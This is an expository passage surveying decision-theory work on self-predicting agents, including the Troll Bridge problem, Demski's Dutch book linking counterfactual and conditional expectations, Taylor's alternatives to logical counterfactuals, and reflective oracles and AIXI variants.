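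In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives two tests for telling a real Troll Bridge from a troll that merely punishes exploration. First, crossing must be impossible whatever the agent believes at the start. A troll that only punishes exploration fails this test because the optimistic learner gets across. A harsher troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, so nobody could build up a record or get across. But this troll fails the second test, which requires that the agent still seem to have a way out that it refuses to take. An agent that gets burned every time it puts its hand in the fire is right to stop, but in the real Troll Bridge the agent could cross unharmed.

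### Making the market slower to believe a proof

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a technical post that predates Demski's 2019 account, examines an earlier form of the claim about logical inductors and calls it "rather sketchy". In the post's version of the problem, crossing successfully is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0.

Löb's theorem applies only if a proof that crossing is bad would stop the agent from choosing to cross. The post finds that such a proof probably would stop an agent that uses the standard algorithm for a logical inductor. The algorithm limits each trader's possible losses, but it counts only losses that are consistent with the theorems proved so far. A bet on a proved sentence can't lose, so the algorithm doesn't limit its size. If a proof appeared that crossing leads to an explosion, some trader could bet enough on that sentence to drive up its price.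 The agent would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

The post therefore changes the market so that a trader can buy or sell only as many tickets as its budget and worst-case results allow, even on a proved sentence. It also adds a rich trader called the enforcer, which buys whenever the price of "crossing succeeds", conditional on crossing, falls below 51 cents. The enforcer can keep the price above 50.5 cents as long as its money lasts, and since staying is worth about 50 cents, the agent crosses. Most of these crossings are deliberate and succeed, so the enforcer usually gets $1 for a ticket that cost it 51 cents or less. The traders who bet against the bridge lose money on average. If a proof of disaster appeared, they couldn't bet enough to overcome the enforcer, so the proof wouldn't stop the agent, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

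It is uncertain whether news of successful crossings arrives at least as fast as news of explosions, and if it doesn't, the enforcer could run out of money in the meantime. The post also relies on an unproved variant of a theorem about gamblers, according to which a player who keeps betting at bad odds against someone much richer will almost certainly never catch up. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some quickly computable traders can exploit its slowness to accept proofs. According to the post, every theorem in the original paper on logical inductors still holds for this market, but the solution is "horribly hacky" and the true one would probably not need random exploration.

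In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects in principle to solving Troll Bridge by letting the market accept proofs slowly. Anyone who knows a proof can make a risk-free profit from a slow market, which is normally a reason to make it faster. In Troll Bridge, making it faster leads the agent to much worse decisions. But without an independent reason to keep the market slow, doing so is an exception made just for this one problem.

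A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the proof. A person might reason, "I'm generally sensible, so I'll be fine", and walk across. Demski replies that an agent needs some rule for when to stop, and that the obvious ones don't work. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its estimates are least reliable. The commenter also proposes letting the agent go back to its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. But it will then think the same thoughts again, unless it remembers enough to avoid them, in which case it may be able to work out what it forgot.

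### The real smoking lesion

Demski thinks the underlying fault is that both agents treat an act as if it were an observation. The proof-based agent adds "I cross" to its axioms, and the probabilistic agent conditions on it. Each then looks at what the world is like with that addition. He compares the result to the smoking lesion and has come to think Troll Bridge is the better example.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
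|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Faulty logic |
| Act it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that comes with it | Cancer | The explosion |
| What the agent does | Abstains | Stays |

The agent that takes the $10 bill only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits makes the same mistake. But the lesion would cause cancer and the cosmic ray would damage the circuits whatever the smoker or the agent thought. In Troll Bridge, the correlation comes from the agent's own reasoning. A sound agent concludes that only a faulty agent would cross, so it doesn't cross, and this makes its conclusion true.

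Ellery Eells's tickle defence, which relies on self-knowledge, can't help. The troll reacts to the probability that the agent gives to crossing, so Eells's remedy would be for the agent to notice that this probability is above zero. But the agent is also certain that if it crosses, the probability was zero. If it were certain of both, it would be certain that it won't cross, and its probability of crossing would be zero. An agent that gives crossing a probability of 0.01 must therefore give at least 0.01 to the false claim that this probability is zero.

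Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any theory with a separate notion of what an act would bring about. The earlier post makes a similar diagnosis. Its proof reasons from the act back to the search that caused it, whereas someone using a causal graph cuts an act off from its causes before working out its effects. A commenter points out that someone who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step onto it. However, there is no generally accepted way to cut the links when they are logical rather than causal.

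### Is the agent right to doubt itself?

Several commenters find the proof-based agent perfectly sensible. They argue that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it should not cross.

Demski answers with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so she concludes that she shouldn't make the move. She ought to judge the move by its consequences before asking what kind of player would make it.

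The commenter objects that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move is evidence that today is a bad day and that more mistakes will follow. Demski concedes this but insists that the move must look foolish for some reason other than the expected mistakes. If the player expects mistakes only because the move is foolish, and thinks the move is foolish only because she expects mistakes, her reasoning is circular.

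By that standard, he is willing to excuse the proof-based agent. It never takes risks and can't prove the bridge safe, so it has a reason, independent of the explosion, to think crossing foolish. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it may take risks and nothing it knew beforehand suggested that crossing was foolish. Even if some doubt about its own logic was appropriate, it ends up with a certainty it can't justify. This seems right, so the case against evidential reasoning rests on the probabilistic proof.

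Another commenter defends the idea that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent. The commenter argues that seeing a ball stop and keep rolling at the same time would make the observer's logic inconsistent, and so would seeing an agent do what its program implies it won't do. Demski doesn't find this absurd in itself, but he objects that the agent expects an explosion only because it expects one, and that it does badly as a result.

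### A troll made to measure

Another objection is that the first proof depends on the agent's default act. If the agent crosses when it finds no useful proof, then crossing no longer shows that its logic is inconsistent, and step 2 fails. Demski replies that an agent's sanity shouldn't depend on its default, since nobody could know in advance which one to give it. The troll can also adapt by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Demski says he hasn't checked this variant in detail, but the argument seems to carry over. After proving S, the agent can now cross in two ways, and the troll blows up the bridge either way. The agent no longer reasons as if it controlled arithmetic, but it is still certain of the explosion for a circular reason.

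A troll that adapts to each agent may seem unfair. A commenter argues that almost every decision theory would fail if a dumb crossing were defined as any crossing made despite a proof that it is bad. Demski replies that the definition must be one that the theory's own defenders would accept. A troll that punishes every agent that doesn't reason from proofs assumes that reasoning from proofs is correct, and the right choice against such a troll is not to cross. Defining a crossing as dumb if it results from the chicken rule meets his requirement, because the rule's defenders don't think it gives an agent a good reason to act.

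Demski says such trolls aren't high on his list of worries. He uses outlandish examples because it is hard to work out what a theory implies in a complicated real situation. He also allows that the problem may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. But the same problem could arise without a troll if something went wrong when the agent acted for a reason other than the expected benefit. The security interviewer who can read an applicant's source code is close to such a case.

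### Positive probability and respect for proofs

The agent at the bridge has no false belief about the payoff, unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem that wrongly thinks the ten is a forgery and never tests that belief. S is a theorem and a sound agent never crosses, so nothing contradicts S, and no bet conditional on crossing exposes the problem. The agent's conditional expectation misleads it even though the agent is coherent, gives both acts a positive probability and believes everything it can prove.

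Dropping the chicken rule is an unattractive answer because it would bring back the spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than Troll Bridge.

Nor can one simply add Haim Gaifman's rule AC#, on which an act must be independent of anything it has no bearing on. The agent's probability of crossing is already fixed when it acts, so its choice has no influence on whether that probability is above zero. Call it safe if it is. AC# then requires

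P(cross & safe) = P(cross) · P(safe).

The agent has proved that it won't cross if it is safe, so the left side is zero. Its probability of crossing is positive, so its probability of being safe must be zero. An agent that satisfies AC#, believes this proof and keeps a positive probability of crossing must therefore be falsely certain that its probability of crossing is zero. To avoid this, Demski later proposed letting the agent choose by counterfactual expectations that don't have to follow from what it can prove.

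## 2020 to 2022: requiring counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree

If an agent's counterfactual expectations don't have to follow from what it can prove, something else must constrain them, or the agent could expect a large payoff from any act it liked. Demski proposes that they should equal its conditional expectations, so that what the agent thinks it would get by taking an act matches what it expects to get on learning that it takes that act. In 2020 he published a Dutch book against agents that violate this condition. The following year, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he tried to combine the condition with a solution to the Troll Bridge problem.

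### Counterfactuals as opinions

Demski long doubted that counterfactuals could solve Troll Bridge, because nobody could say which counterfactuals about logic were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to identify them. The people who worked out the probability axioms asked only which opinions about something like the chance of rain fit together, so they didn't have to settle how likely rain is. On the subjective view of counterfactuals, agents may likewise disagree widely about what would have happened, and the theorist looks for the few conditions that every rational agent's views must meet.

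The weakest such condition is about acts the agent does take. Write C(A | B) for "if B were true, A would be true". Then

C(A | B) & B → A.

An agent can test a counterfactual about an act by performing it. If the agent believes it would get nothing by taking the $10 bill, but takes the bill and gets $10, its belief was false. The condition has no effect on beliefs about acts the agent never performs, so an agent that thinks the $10 bill is a forgery and always takes the $5 bill satisfies it forever.

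Demski calls the theory built on this condition permissive causal decision theory. Its agent always takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation. There is no chicken rule and no forced exploration, and any further axioms must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. (Demski uses "causal" in Eisenstat's broad sense, which doesn't require physical causes.)

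This agent can cross the Troll Bridge. The argument against crossing relies on the agent refusing to cross if it has a proof that crossing is bad. A permissive agent can have such a proof and still think it would gain 10 by crossing, so that step fails. But Demski thinks the theory allows too much.

### A ticket bought before the choice and sold during it

A small version of Newcomb's problem illustrates his Dutch book. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. It then has these expectations.

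| | Conditional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | 0.5 × 10 = $5 |
| Take both | $1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = $6 |

Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for $2. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays the agent's winnings minus $5, so the agent receives $5 if the box is full and owes $5 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays nothing. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1.

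| Time | Offer | What the agent thinks the ticket is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Buy for $2 | 0.5 × (10 − 5) = $2.50 | Buys |
| During the choice, if it takes one box | Sell for $1 | 5 − 5 = $0 | Sells |
| During the choice, if it takes both | Sell for $1 | $0, since the ticket is void | Sells |

The agent loses $1 whichever option it takes. When it buys the ticket, it is unsure what it will choose later, so it uses its ordinary conditional probabilities. When it makes the choice, "take one box and sell" is one of its options, and a causal agent compares options by their counterfactual expectations.

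The same method works for any act a that has positive probability and whose conditional expectation E(a) differs from its counterfactual expectation C(a). The bookmaker writes a ticket on the difference between the agent's winnings and C(a), with the sign chosen so that the agent expects to profit. Before the choice, the ticket is worth

P(a) · |E(a) − C(a)|,

and during the choice it is worth nothing. The bookmaker can take almost the whole of this amount by buying the ticket back for a cent. If the two expectations are equal, the ticket is worthless from the start.

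The argument doesn't settle which expectation should change. Gaifman's rule AC# also makes the two agree, but by changing the conditional expectations to match the counterfactual ones. It does this by making acts independent of anything they have no bearing on. However, an agent that knows the predictor is perfect can't sincerely treat the prediction as independent of its choice. Demski changes the counterfactual expectations instead, so his agent thinks it would get $10 by taking one box and $1 by taking both, and it takes one.

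The same demand seems to give the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem, where it would require the agent to believe that smoking would give it cancer. Demski's view of such cases resembles Ellery Eells's tickle defence. On this view, an agent about to choose can regard something as correlated with its choice only if that thing carries information about the choice that the agent lacks. A perfect predictor has such information, but when the predictor knows no more than the agent, Demski thinks even an evidential agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Like Eells's defence, this view has the weakness of requiring the agent to have nearly perfect self-knowledge.

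Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar argument to Demski's in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which an agent following causal decision theory accepts an expected loss, and extend it to a Dutch book over time. Schwarz discusses a two-stage case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which an agent decides whether to press a button and then whether to accept a bet. Ahmed assumes that the agent should accept the bet. Pressing then costs the agent 50 cents for certain. Not pressing gains it 50 cents if a predictor foresaw that choice, and loses it $1.50 if the predictor foresaw pressing. An agent that gives probability 0.6 to the predictor having foreseen pressing expects to lose 70 cents by not pressing, so causal decision theory recommends pressing. An agent confident enough that the predictor foresaw not pressing would not press, so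 whether the agent takes the certain loss depends on its initial probabilities.

Losing money in one contrived case is weak evidence against a decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. He gives a case with successive choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. He is arguing against the use of average winnings to judge between theories. A Dutch book is meant to be stronger evidence, because the agent can see from its own beliefs that it will lose.

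### What the bookmaker needs

The most important assumption is that the act has positive probability. A causal theorist can say that a rational agent knows it will take both boxes, so it gives taking one box probability zero and won't pay anything for the ticket. The agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations agree about the act it takes, which is all the weakest condition requires. They can differ about the other act without the agent losing any money.

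Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain what they will do, even if they know their own decision rule. He also treats a decision theory as a source of advice, which should be good even for agents that might not follow it. Causal decision theorists give such advice when they say what a smoker ought to do without assuming that the smoker is a causal decision theorist.

For acts of probability zero, Demski has only a weaker result. The bookmaker can pay the agent to accept a ticket the agent considers worthless, then later charge the agent to take the ticket back. If the agent never takes the act, the ticket is void and the agent keeps the payment. But causal decision theory still ranks taking the act and paying to cancel the ticket above taking the act and keeping the ticket, which Demski considers bad enough.

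A related objection concerns the source of the positive probability. Suppose the agent always intends to take both boxes, but a random device makes it take one box in 1 round out of 100, and the predictor foresees this. The counterfactual expectation of taking one box is $0.10 and its conditional expectation is $10, so the ticket is worth 9.9 cents beforehand. The bookmaker sells it for 8 cents and offers to buy it back for 4. In 99 rounds the agent sells it back and loses 4 cents, for a total loss of $3.96. In the remaining round the device acts before the agent can sell, and the ticket pays $9.90, for a profit of $9.82, which leaves the agent $5.86 ahead over the 100 rounds.

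Demski accepts that this agent isn't exploited, but says that causal decision theory would have advised it to sell in the last round too. That shows something odd about the advice, but the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, so in this case the argument is weaker than an ordinary Dutch book.

The bookmaker's bets also must not change anything else. A ticket that pays if the agent takes one box might tempt the agent to take one box, which would change the probability on which the ticket's price depends. Demski answers that the bets can be a thousand times smaller than the stakes of the choice itself, so the ticket could affect the choice only if the two options were almost exactly tied. While choosing, the agent doesn't think the ticket is worth anything anyway. He concedes that this isn't completely convincing and that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence.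 Spohn and Levi held that bets on one's present choice reveal no beliefs, so they would have rejected the argument at the first ticket.

Some readers thought the agent could reasonably change its mind between the two offers, because when it considers taking one box, it has the added information that it takes one box. Demski says considering an act isn't learning that one will take it. Even if it were, the agent sells the ticket whichever act it considers. If it can foresee that it will want to sell the ticket no matter what it learns, it shouldn't buy it. The bookmaker also knows nothing the agent doesn't, since the prices depend only on the agent's own probabilities and expectations.

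### Agreement in fact but not under every supposition

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to have only one kind of expectation. Demski calls this the inferential theory, because the agent works out what an act would bring about by treating the act as information. This leaves no gap between the two expectations for a bookmaker to exploit, but the same reasoning leads agents to refuse to cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem.

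Demski's solution requires the two expectations to agree in the agent's actual situation but lets them differ in situations the agent only supposes. If the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations happen to be the same, no bookmaker can exploit it.

The argument against crossing starts by supposing that the agent can prove crossing would get it −10, which lowers its conditional expectation of crossing to −10. In the original argument, that left only the chicken rule as a reason to cross. Here the agent still has a counterfactual expectation of 10, so it can cross because it expects to gain. The troll then leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.

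Being able to prove that crossing is bad therefore no longer implies that crossing is bad, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the proof, nothing lowers the agent's actual conditional expectation, which can stay at 10. The disagreement between counterfactual and conditional expectations that blocks the proof occurs only in a situation that never arises, so no bookmaker can profit from it.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. Such a troll punishes every agent that departs from evidential decision theory, and agents that follow the theory don't cross, so no agent could cross safely and staying wouldn't be a mistake.

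A harder objection, from a commenter, is that if the counterfactual expectations come from some definite system of reasoning, a troll could blow up the bridge when that system is inconsistent, and the original argument might then work inside the system. Demski agrees that this is a serious concern. He hopes to avoid it by keeping the system too weak to carry out the argument, but a system that starts weak could come to believe a stronger logic by learning. He aims to make crossing permissible for a rational agent and doesn't claim to guarantee that every rational agent crosses.

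There is another reason, which has nothing to do with trolls, not to require agreement under every supposition. Suppose a conditional sentence A → B had a probability that always equalled P(B | A), even after the agent learned whether B was true. Robert Stalnaker once proposed an equation of this kind for ordinary "if" sentences. Splitting the probability according to whether B is true gives

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) · P(B) + P(A → B | not-B) · P(not-B)

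= P(B | A & B) · P(B) + P(B | A & not-B) · P(not-B)

= 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(not-B) = P(B).

So P(B | A) would equal P(B) for every A and B. A student's probability of passing if she studies, for example, would be no higher than her overall probability of passing. Demski had hoped for a similar equation for counterfactuals. When a commenter asked about it, he raised this argument and called the damage to Stalnaker's idea "pretty damning". An agent can avoid this result by treating the counterfactual probability as a basic number instead of the probability of a sentence, or by requiring the equation to hold only in fact.

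Without a rule that makes the counterfactual and conditional expectations equal, it is hard to explain why they would agree. Demski wants a theory, which he calls restrictive counterfactual decision theory, with extra conditions that make the two expectations converge as the agent gains experience. These conditions must ensure convergence wherever feedback is good, without allowing a proof about an act to determine the act's counterfactual expectation.

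### Why experience may not correct a causal hypothesis

Ordinary learning doesn't seem to make counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. Demski's example is the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem, played repeatedly by an agent whose beliefs are the prices in a logical inductor's market. Some traders bet on a physical hypothesis, that the boxes are already filled and the choice doesn't affect them. Others bet that the prediction correlates with the choice. If p is the agent's probability of taking one box, the two groups of traders expect the following.

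| p | Physical: one box, 10p | Physical: both, 1 + 10p | Rival: one box | Rival: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is certain what it will do, both hypotheses correctly predict the payoff of the act it takes, so experience gives no reason to favour either. When p is 0.5, their predictions differ. The physical hypothesis predicts $5 for taking one box and $6 for taking both, but the agent gets $10 for taking one and $1 for taking both. The rival hypothesis predicts both payoffs correctly, so its supporters should make money.

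Suppose the physical hypothesis sets the prices. A trader who supports the rival hypothesis buys for $5 a ticket that pays what the agent would get by taking one box, and sells for $6 a ticket that pays what it would get by taking both. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the first ticket. But the agent now knows it took one box, so p is 1, and the physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have paid $11. The price of the second ticket rises from $6 to $11, so the trader loses $5 on it.

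| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One-box ticket, bought at $5 | worth $10, gain $5 | worth $0, loss $5 |
| Two-box ticket, sold at $6 | worth $11, loss $5 | worth $1, gain $5 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |
| Total if tickets on the untaken act are void | gain $5 | gain $5 |

The loss comes from a ticket about something that didn't happen. No result settles it, so its price depends on what other traders believe, and most of them believe the physical hypothesis. Other trades do no better on average. For any p, a one-box ticket bought at 10p dollars ends up worth $10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it is a fair bet. The agent can keep believing that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, although it has never got more than $1 by doing so.

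The physical hypothesis may not survive. A commenter points out that an unsettled ticket could trade at any price between what the two groups will pay, and at some of those prices the rival's supporters would profit. Demski says he tried to show that the physical hypothesis must lose, but hadn't managed to.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. A permissive agent that believes the physical hypothesis takes one box only to learn something, so it may suspect that the predictor fills the box to reward curiosity and would leave it empty if the agent wanted the $10 for its own sake. No experiment by this agent could refute that suspicion. Demski replies that a learning rule shouldn't favour such a belief forever, since a rule that did would also prevent other agents from learning by experiment. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat eventually accepted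 the Dutch book argument too.

### Contracts that don't respond to proofs

One remedy, suggested by the last row of the table, is for the seller of a ticket to return the stake whenever the agent doesn't take the act. Beliefs about untaken acts then no longer affect anyone's profits, and the rival hypothesis wins $5 a round. Ordinary conditional bets work this way, but they would bring back the Troll Bridge problem.

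Conditional bets are a problem here because traders build them out of ordinary tickets. If traders have a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, a ticket on "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" is worthless, so the price of a bet that the bridge holds, conditional on crossing, falls to zero, even if the agent has crossed safely a thousand times.

Demski suggests making the conditional bet a single contract that nobody can split. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, pays nothing if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, and returns the stake if the agent stays. A trader who believes the proof can sell this contract, but profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If the agent keeps crossing safely, the trader pays out $1 every time and runs out of money, so the price can stay high despite the proof.

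The modified market discussed in connection with Troll Bridge was slow to adjust its prices to any proof. Here the market can adjust immediately, except in the prices of the contracts that guide the agent's choices. Demski admits that this arrangement sounds like a hack.

Treating the contract's price as the agent's conditional probability also raises a philosophical problem, because P(A | B) can then differ from P(A & B)/P(B) even when P(B) is well above zero. As far as Demski knows, philosophers who take conditional probability as basic still accept the ratio wherever it is defined. Demski would be giving it up even there. To explain why the original betting argument for the ratio doesn't apply, he would also have to show that traders can't combine the contract with ordinary tickets to make a sure profit, and he doesn't show this.

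The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because a contract on an act it never takes always returns the stake and so can have any price. The rule needn't bring back the Troll Bridge argument. An agent might cross because of the rule or because the contract's price was high, and in the second case it crosses for a good reason.

### Exploring when the information is worth it

Requiring the counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree doesn't help the agent that thinks the ten is a forgery. Both of its expectations for taking the ten are zero, so there is no difference for a bookmaker to exploit. The agent has to try the ten to find out whether it is real.

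Demski doesn't want to force the agent to explore, because it would eventually take disastrous acts. He relies on the value of information instead. An agent that cares about the future will sometimes take an act that looks worse now because the result could improve its later choices.

Suppose the agent gives the ten a 1 per cent chance of being genuine and will face the same choice n more times. Trying the ten once costs it 5 − 0.1 = $4.90 in expectation. If the ten is genuine, the agent gains an extra $5 in each later round, so the expected later gain is 0.01 × 5 × n = 0.05n dollars. The experiment is worthwhile if n is more than 98. An agent that is certain the ten is a forgery never tries it, however long it expects to play. The benefit of experimenting also depends on surviving to use the result, and a pilot who thinks that flying at the ground would probably kill her does not expect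 to.

Demski conjectures that a disagreement between the counterfactual and conditional expectations would encourage exploration. If the agent gives some weight to the hypothesis that its conditional expectation is right, and the difference is large, it has a reason to take the act and find out. An agent that is patient enough and isn't afraid of traps, meaning acts whose harm it can't undo, would keep testing until the two expectations agreed, while an impatient or fearful agent might never resolve the disagreement. For the permissive theory, he thinks a guarantee of learning would also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, where experiments alone can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

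One of the developers of infra-Bayesianism questioned whether betting arguments are the right foundation for these constraints, asking why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if its environment contains no such traders. The developer preferred to derive conditions on belief from guarantees about how well the agent does. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of the world, aims for such a guarantee. If the world fits one of these partial hypotheses, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the hypothesis implies it can.

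Demski accepts that this is a weakness of his approach, but thinks Dutch books have led to too many attractive principles to abandon the method. He also finds it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross in Troll Bridge, because they would discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge. This wouldn't explain what was wrong with the argument against crossing. But if good guarantees are available, that explanation matters mostly to people who want to understand counterfactuals. Demski doesn't claim that an agent must respect logic in his sense to be rational.

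### Doing without impossible worlds

All of this assumes that an agent can make sense of what would happen if its program returned an output it doesn't actually return. Jessica Taylor (2020), in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, doubts that anyone can give a good account of such impossible worlds. A robot learns that its source code is A and takes act X. Later it runs A and finds that A always returns X in those circumstances. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but reasoning about that world soon leads to contradictions.

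One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, and it can compare sentences such as "if I take Y, I get $10". Once it knows that it took X, every sentence beginning "if I took Y" is trivially true, and the robot stops using such sentences. The agents that choose by proof already work this way. Taylor accepts that this approach leaves them open to spurious proofs, that they probably need the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

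Taylor prefers the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an act to every possible history of observations, and one program can't have two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its source code would have been something other than A, and it wouldn't have seen that its code was A. This imagined world contains no contradiction, and a proof that A returns X doesn't imply anything absurd about taking Y, because the robot's code there isn't A. She therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary. The drawback is that what the robot has already seen depends on what it does later.

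Demski objects that the imagined world may be too different from the real one. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that goes right despite that experience. Someone might have written such a program in a strange world where going right pays well. If the agent assigns a 10 per cent chance to a $100 payment and otherwise expects $5, it values going right at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.50. This is more than the $10 for going left, so it goes right.

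Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises money choosing the smaller sum. An agent that goes right should conclude that it isn't a pure maximiser. She grants that this makes the problem resemble the smoking lesion. It also resembles the case of the agent that takes the $10 bill only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, since in each case the agent reasons from an act to whatever would have caused that act. A commenter suggests imagining a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation, which keeps the rest of the world much as it is. Taylor accepts this as a version of her proposal, but says that some ways of altering the code amount to inserting a stupid exception, which a troll could punish.

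### A theory without a construction

Demski's restrictive theory was a list of requirements. He had no set of axioms that met them and no algorithm for setting the prices of his contracts. He thought that he, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had seen something like the contracts worked out for logical inductors before, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He suspected that the earlier version responded to proofs anyway. Several of the results he hoped for, including that the two expectations would converge, were conjectures.

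Readers later asked whether anyone had done the mathematics. One of them outlined a candidate method that builds counterfactuals from statements of the form "what would be true if this quantity had that value". The reader claimed that an agent using it crosses the Troll Bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations would agree if it also explored at random and nothing treated its random acts differently from its other acts. Whether it takes one box in Newcomb's problem depends on how the problem is written down. The reader hadn't fully formalised the idea and had no account of how such an agent would learn.

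Even a successful construction would not remove some misleading correlations. In Evidential Blackmail, an agent whose counterfactual expectations must match its conditional ones still pays the researcher, although agents that pay lose far more on average than agents that refuse. Demski assigns such problems to a separate part of decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy before it sees any message.

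## 2015 to 2026: conditions on what a self-predicting agent believes and learns

Demski hoped that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would come to agree as it gained experience. This can happen only if the agent's prior gives the truth a nonzero probability, because an agent never comes to believe something it initially gave probability zero. For an agent that predicts itself, the truth includes how the agent works.

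### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet in the same game again and again. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might follow and updates it by Bayes' rule. The prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the process that in fact generates the player's experience. If that probability is w, then for every history x,

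P(x) ≥ w · (true probability of x).

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the player's predictions about the whole future then almost certainly approach the true probabilities. This holds even if the world changes, so the other players may be learning too. The total error is also limited. If giving probability one half to something that was certain to happen counts as one bit of error, the expected total over the player's whole life is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the probability the player initially gave the truth. That is about 10 bits if w is one in a thousand. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who meet the condition and choose best responses end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

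The condition is hard to meet when players reason about one another. Suppose Ann has a list of strategies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a list for Ann. Ann works out her best response, which may not be on Bob's list. Bob can add it, but that changes his own best response, which may now be missing from Ann's list. If she adds it, her best response changes too. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that each player's list must therefore include the other's best response from the start.

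AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has the same problem. Its prior covers roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute what AIXI does, so its prior leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. Neither agent is therefore guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

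### Oracles that sometimes toss a coin

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this circularity. They considered programs that can query an oracle with questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. An oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question must be wrong about some programs. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong, because a yes makes that probability 0 and a no makes it 1.

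A reflective oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For this program it tosses a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.5, which is exactly the threshold, so a random answer was allowed. If the program asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70 per cent of the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle satisfies the rule for all programs at once. (Logical inductors handle self-undermining sentences in a similar way.)

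An agent whose prior covers every program with access to the oracle is itself one of those programs, because it can use the oracle to find its own best act. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to give agents like AIXI a grain of truth in worlds that contain other such agents. They also showed that a computer can approximate some reflective oracle through guesses that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but think it has one serious limitation, which is that the agents need unlimited computing power.

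Reflective oracles also have an odd way of handling programs that never finish. Such a program outputs nothing, but the oracle may divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, which answers questions about a weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Programs that never finish add nothing to this average. With this oracle, however, all agents must share one prior and may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per act, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

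### Predicting acts and observations together

AIXI predicts its observations but treats its acts as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single prior over programs to predict its acts and observations together. When it considers an act, it conditions on that act, so programs that predicted the act gain weight.

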